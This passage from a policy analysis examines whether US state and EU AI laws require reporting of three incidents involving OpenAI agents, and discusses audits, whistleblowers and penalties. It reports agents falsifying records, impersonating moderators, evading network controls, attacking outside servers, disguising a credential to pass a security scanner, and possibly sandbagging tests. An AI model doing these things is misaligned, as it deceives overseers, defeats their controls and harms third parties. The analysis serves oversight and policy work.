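- the manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

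Of the three incidents, the one at Hugging Face comes closest to meeting the law's conditions. Some of the agents falsified parts of their records. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, the first two conditions hold. The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill.

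The wiki incident is a weaker case. The agents impersonated the site's moderators, but that deceived outsiders rather than OpenAI. They also evaded OpenAI's network controls, but whether that was deception is debatable. The Medicare model attacked someone else's server, and nothing published suggests that it tried to hide this from OpenAI.

The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. The act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk or how large the increase must be. Suppose a developer estimated the chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 10,000, then raised the estimate to 1 in 5,000 after an incident. It could call the increase "material" because the risk doubled, or immaterial because the risk rose by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The developer makes that decision first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that there was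 a decision to make.

In an earlier case, OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner during internal use. That looks like deception aimed at the company's controls, and no test was designed to provoke it. Whether SB 53 required a report therefore depends almost entirely on whether the incident showed an increase in catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define what counts as an increase. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a model deceives its developer to get past a security control outside a test of deception, and would let the state judge how serious the incident was.

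The clause could also cover sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability is deceiving its developer, and the exclusion wouldn't apply because the test is designed to measure skill. However, the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers the deception, and OpenAI found that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra.

### The EU AI Act and events during testing

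*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act does not specify a number of days.

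OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code commits them to reducing risks, reporting safety incidents and taking corrective measures, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test the models and must monitor them once they are on the market.

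The EU's penalties are much larger than those in the American states. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack was a "serious incident". It killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and nobody has shown that it seriously harmed property. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in the definition vague or undefined. OpenAI may have reported the attack because it thought the law required it, or because reporting was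 easier than arguing with its regulator.

Some legal experts and a Commission official disagree about whether the Act applied to the agents at all. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think it did not cover the attack, which took place during an internal evaluation. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

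The Commission's reading fits the apparent purpose of the exemption, which is to let developers experiment freely while their experiments are contained and affect nobody else. That purpose doesn't cover a model that attacks another company. The weakness of the Commission's reading is that the Act regulates models on the market, and an accident doesn't obviously put a model on the market. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, however, and if OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, the duty to report could apply to that model even on the narrower reading.

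This uncertainty affects most of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed, because they happened during training, testing or internal use. If the exemption covers all of them, the EU's reporting duty will not apply when developers are most likely to run models with reduced safeguards.

### European enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after all three incidents had taken place, and first used them on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One went to developers that the Commission didn't name and concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

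In October, reports identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the companies' recent incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's summary, the article also reported that the Commission found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient. It is not entirely clear whether the October reports described new requests or revealed who had received the first set. Punto Informatico writes that the AI Office sent the requests on the advice of a scientific panel that met on 9 October, but the subjects it lists match those of the August safety requests.

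Most recently, on 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had answered the earlier requests and that her staff were analysing the replies.

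*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Punto Informatico, and Fischer and Presta all call this an investigation, which is fair in everyday language, since the AI Office is trying to find out what happened. But Mondaq describes an information request as a preliminary tool that comes before formal proceedings, and Virkkunen told reporters in November that investigations could still follow. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law and had imposed no penalty.

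Even so, the requests let the AI Office choose the questions, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do. The Commission can require documents showing that a developer has met its obligations, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. OpenAI had excluded the question of a wider pattern from the outside investigation, but the November questions about the number of incidents partly cover it.

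Virkkunen also said that her office had received individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A rule that produces only individual reports can therefore leave a regulator unable to tell how much of the problem it is seeing, and regular totals of incidents would help.

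### Securities filings and other American rules

Some general laws may apply where the AI laws do not. CNA reports that every US state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Those laws would not have helped with the Medicare portal, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards, but only after the company has acted unfairly or deceptively.

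Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The disclosure covers the incident's likely effect on the company itself, so a breach that seriously damages a third party may require no filing if it barely affects the company's finances.

A study of 307 AI incidents at 21 listed companies found that the companies had disclosed only seven of them, or about 2%, in their securities filings. The companies did not necessarily break the law by leaving out the other 300, since many AI incidents are too small to matter to an investor in a large company. The study's count does not separate those from incidents that the companies should have disclosed. The study is better evidence that investor protection is a poor substitute for safety reporting, because a safety regulator needs to know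 whether an incident could happen again with worse results, while investors want to know whether it will cost the company money.

### Whistleblowers

When a company withholds a fact, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

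Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. This channel would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023, who learned little from the staff who knew about Microsoft's test in India.

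If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This standard is hard for the company to meet, which is a strength of the law. Illinois copies most of the California rules and adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients, but leaves out this provision. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

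SB 53's whistleblower protection arguably covers too few people, because it applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds search tasks and finds the company's agents talking on a German wiki may not qualify. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, but that law is not designed for reporting dangers when no rule has been broken.

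Even an employee covered by the act's protections might have had trouble claiming them for reporting the wiki incident. It probably did not count as a critical safety incident, so failing to report it probably did not violate the act. It would also have been hard to describe the messages as a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens the protection for employees who report one.

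The list of recipients also leaves out outside evaluators, journalists and the owners of affected systems. Two employees believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with evaluators, which the company disputes. If the employees are right, this part of SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a small change, and it would suit an industry that is now inviting evaluators into its offices.

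### Federal bills and the White House accord

Legislation introduced in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor, quoted by CNA, calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would cover the wiki and Hugging Face incidents much better than the state laws do, because the duty to report would depend on what the model did rather than the harm that followed. It might not cover the Medicare breach if the model was attacking someone else's system rather than evading OpenAI's oversight, so a federal rule should name unauthorised access separately.

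A broad rule could also produce far too many reports. If a company runs a billion tasks a year and one in 100,000 contains a minor attempt to get around a restriction, it would have 10,000 incidents to report each year. Regulators would struggle to find the serious ones. A workable rule might require companies to report promptly each time a model deceives its developer, or enters or changes a system belonging to someone outside the company, and to report quarterly totals for everything else.

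Senators are also considering a "duty of care", under which companies would have to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One proposal would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence of their precautions. This would make companies disclose more about safeguards, but mainly when asked, so the government would have to know what to ask for.

A federal law would not have to create a second set of paperwork. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits.

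The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, and AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could help with the kind of problem OpenAI's directors had, if managers keep it informed. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment.

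### Recommendations for California

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should put SB 53 into practice. The study calls the law a critical first step and describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

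The three cases provide good support for the recommendation on incidents, but SB 53's review process may not lead California to adopt it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois instead require their agencies to include any recommended updates to the whole act in an annual report. New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements when it makes rules, so it might be able to improve reporting without new legislation.

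Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with an interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports. The Carnegie report discloses these moves, which show how few people have the expertise to write, apply and comply with these rules. The moves don't make the report's recommendations wrong.

### Mandatory audits

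Under SB 315, Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

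The law deals with several problems that arose in the voluntary reviews. The developer can pay its auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The rule on financial interests could exclude an arrangement like Anthropic's with Faculty, whose owner runs a joint business group with Anthropic, but this is uncertain because the law doesn't define a financial interest.

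A company could still pass an audit while withholding a great deal. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor would examine incidents to some extent, but only as the law defines them. An audit of OpenAI's conduct in 2026 might have found nothing wrong with its silence about the wiki.

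Regulators may also see less than the auditor does. When the state agency or attorney general asks for the audit report, the developer has to provide it "with redactions". This falls short of tiered disclosure, since the law guarantees regulators only a redacted version, as it does the public. Another part of the act covers the possibility that the state holds an unredacted copy, and it would be better to require developers to provide one.

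### Penalties and the incentive to report

A common objection to strict rules is that if each report exposes a company to fines and lawsuits, its managers have a reason to describe incidents as minor or to avoid learning about them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that existing proposals differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design and goals. A system meant to help developers learn from mistakes needs many candid reports, while one meant to hold them responsible needs evidence for a penalty.

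The incentive is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that reporting a known incident costs a company C, in legal work, delay and bad publicity. If it stays silent, there is a probability r that the incident comes to light anyway, and it then pays a fine F. Considering only these costs, the company should report if

r × F > C

If the chance of exposure is one in five, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000. A company preparing a major product launch might well expect a damaging report to cost more than that. Under the EU's limit, the company with €20 billion in turnover faces an expected penalty of up to €120 million. Embarrassment over a cover-up would add to the expected loss in both cases.

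A large fine for silence gives a company more reason to disclose incidents, but only those it already knows about. The objection applies most to fines for the incidents themselves, because the company then risks a fine for every incident it discovers.

The state laws largely avoid this mistake. They penalise companies for failing to report, making misleading statements or breaching their own frameworks, but an incident is not in itself a violation. A report could still reveal that a company had breached its framework, so companies still have some reason not to report. None of the three states promises that a prompt report will count in the company's favour. In Europe, according to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The regulator gives up nothing by saying this, and it should make companies a little more willing to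 report.

The Medicare case showed the need for a duty to search for incidents, but none of the three acts contains one. Such a duty could require companies to review a random sample of agent runs each year and have an auditor check the sample. Without it, companies that search harder for misbehaviour will have worse records, and their models will appear less safe than those of companies that never look.
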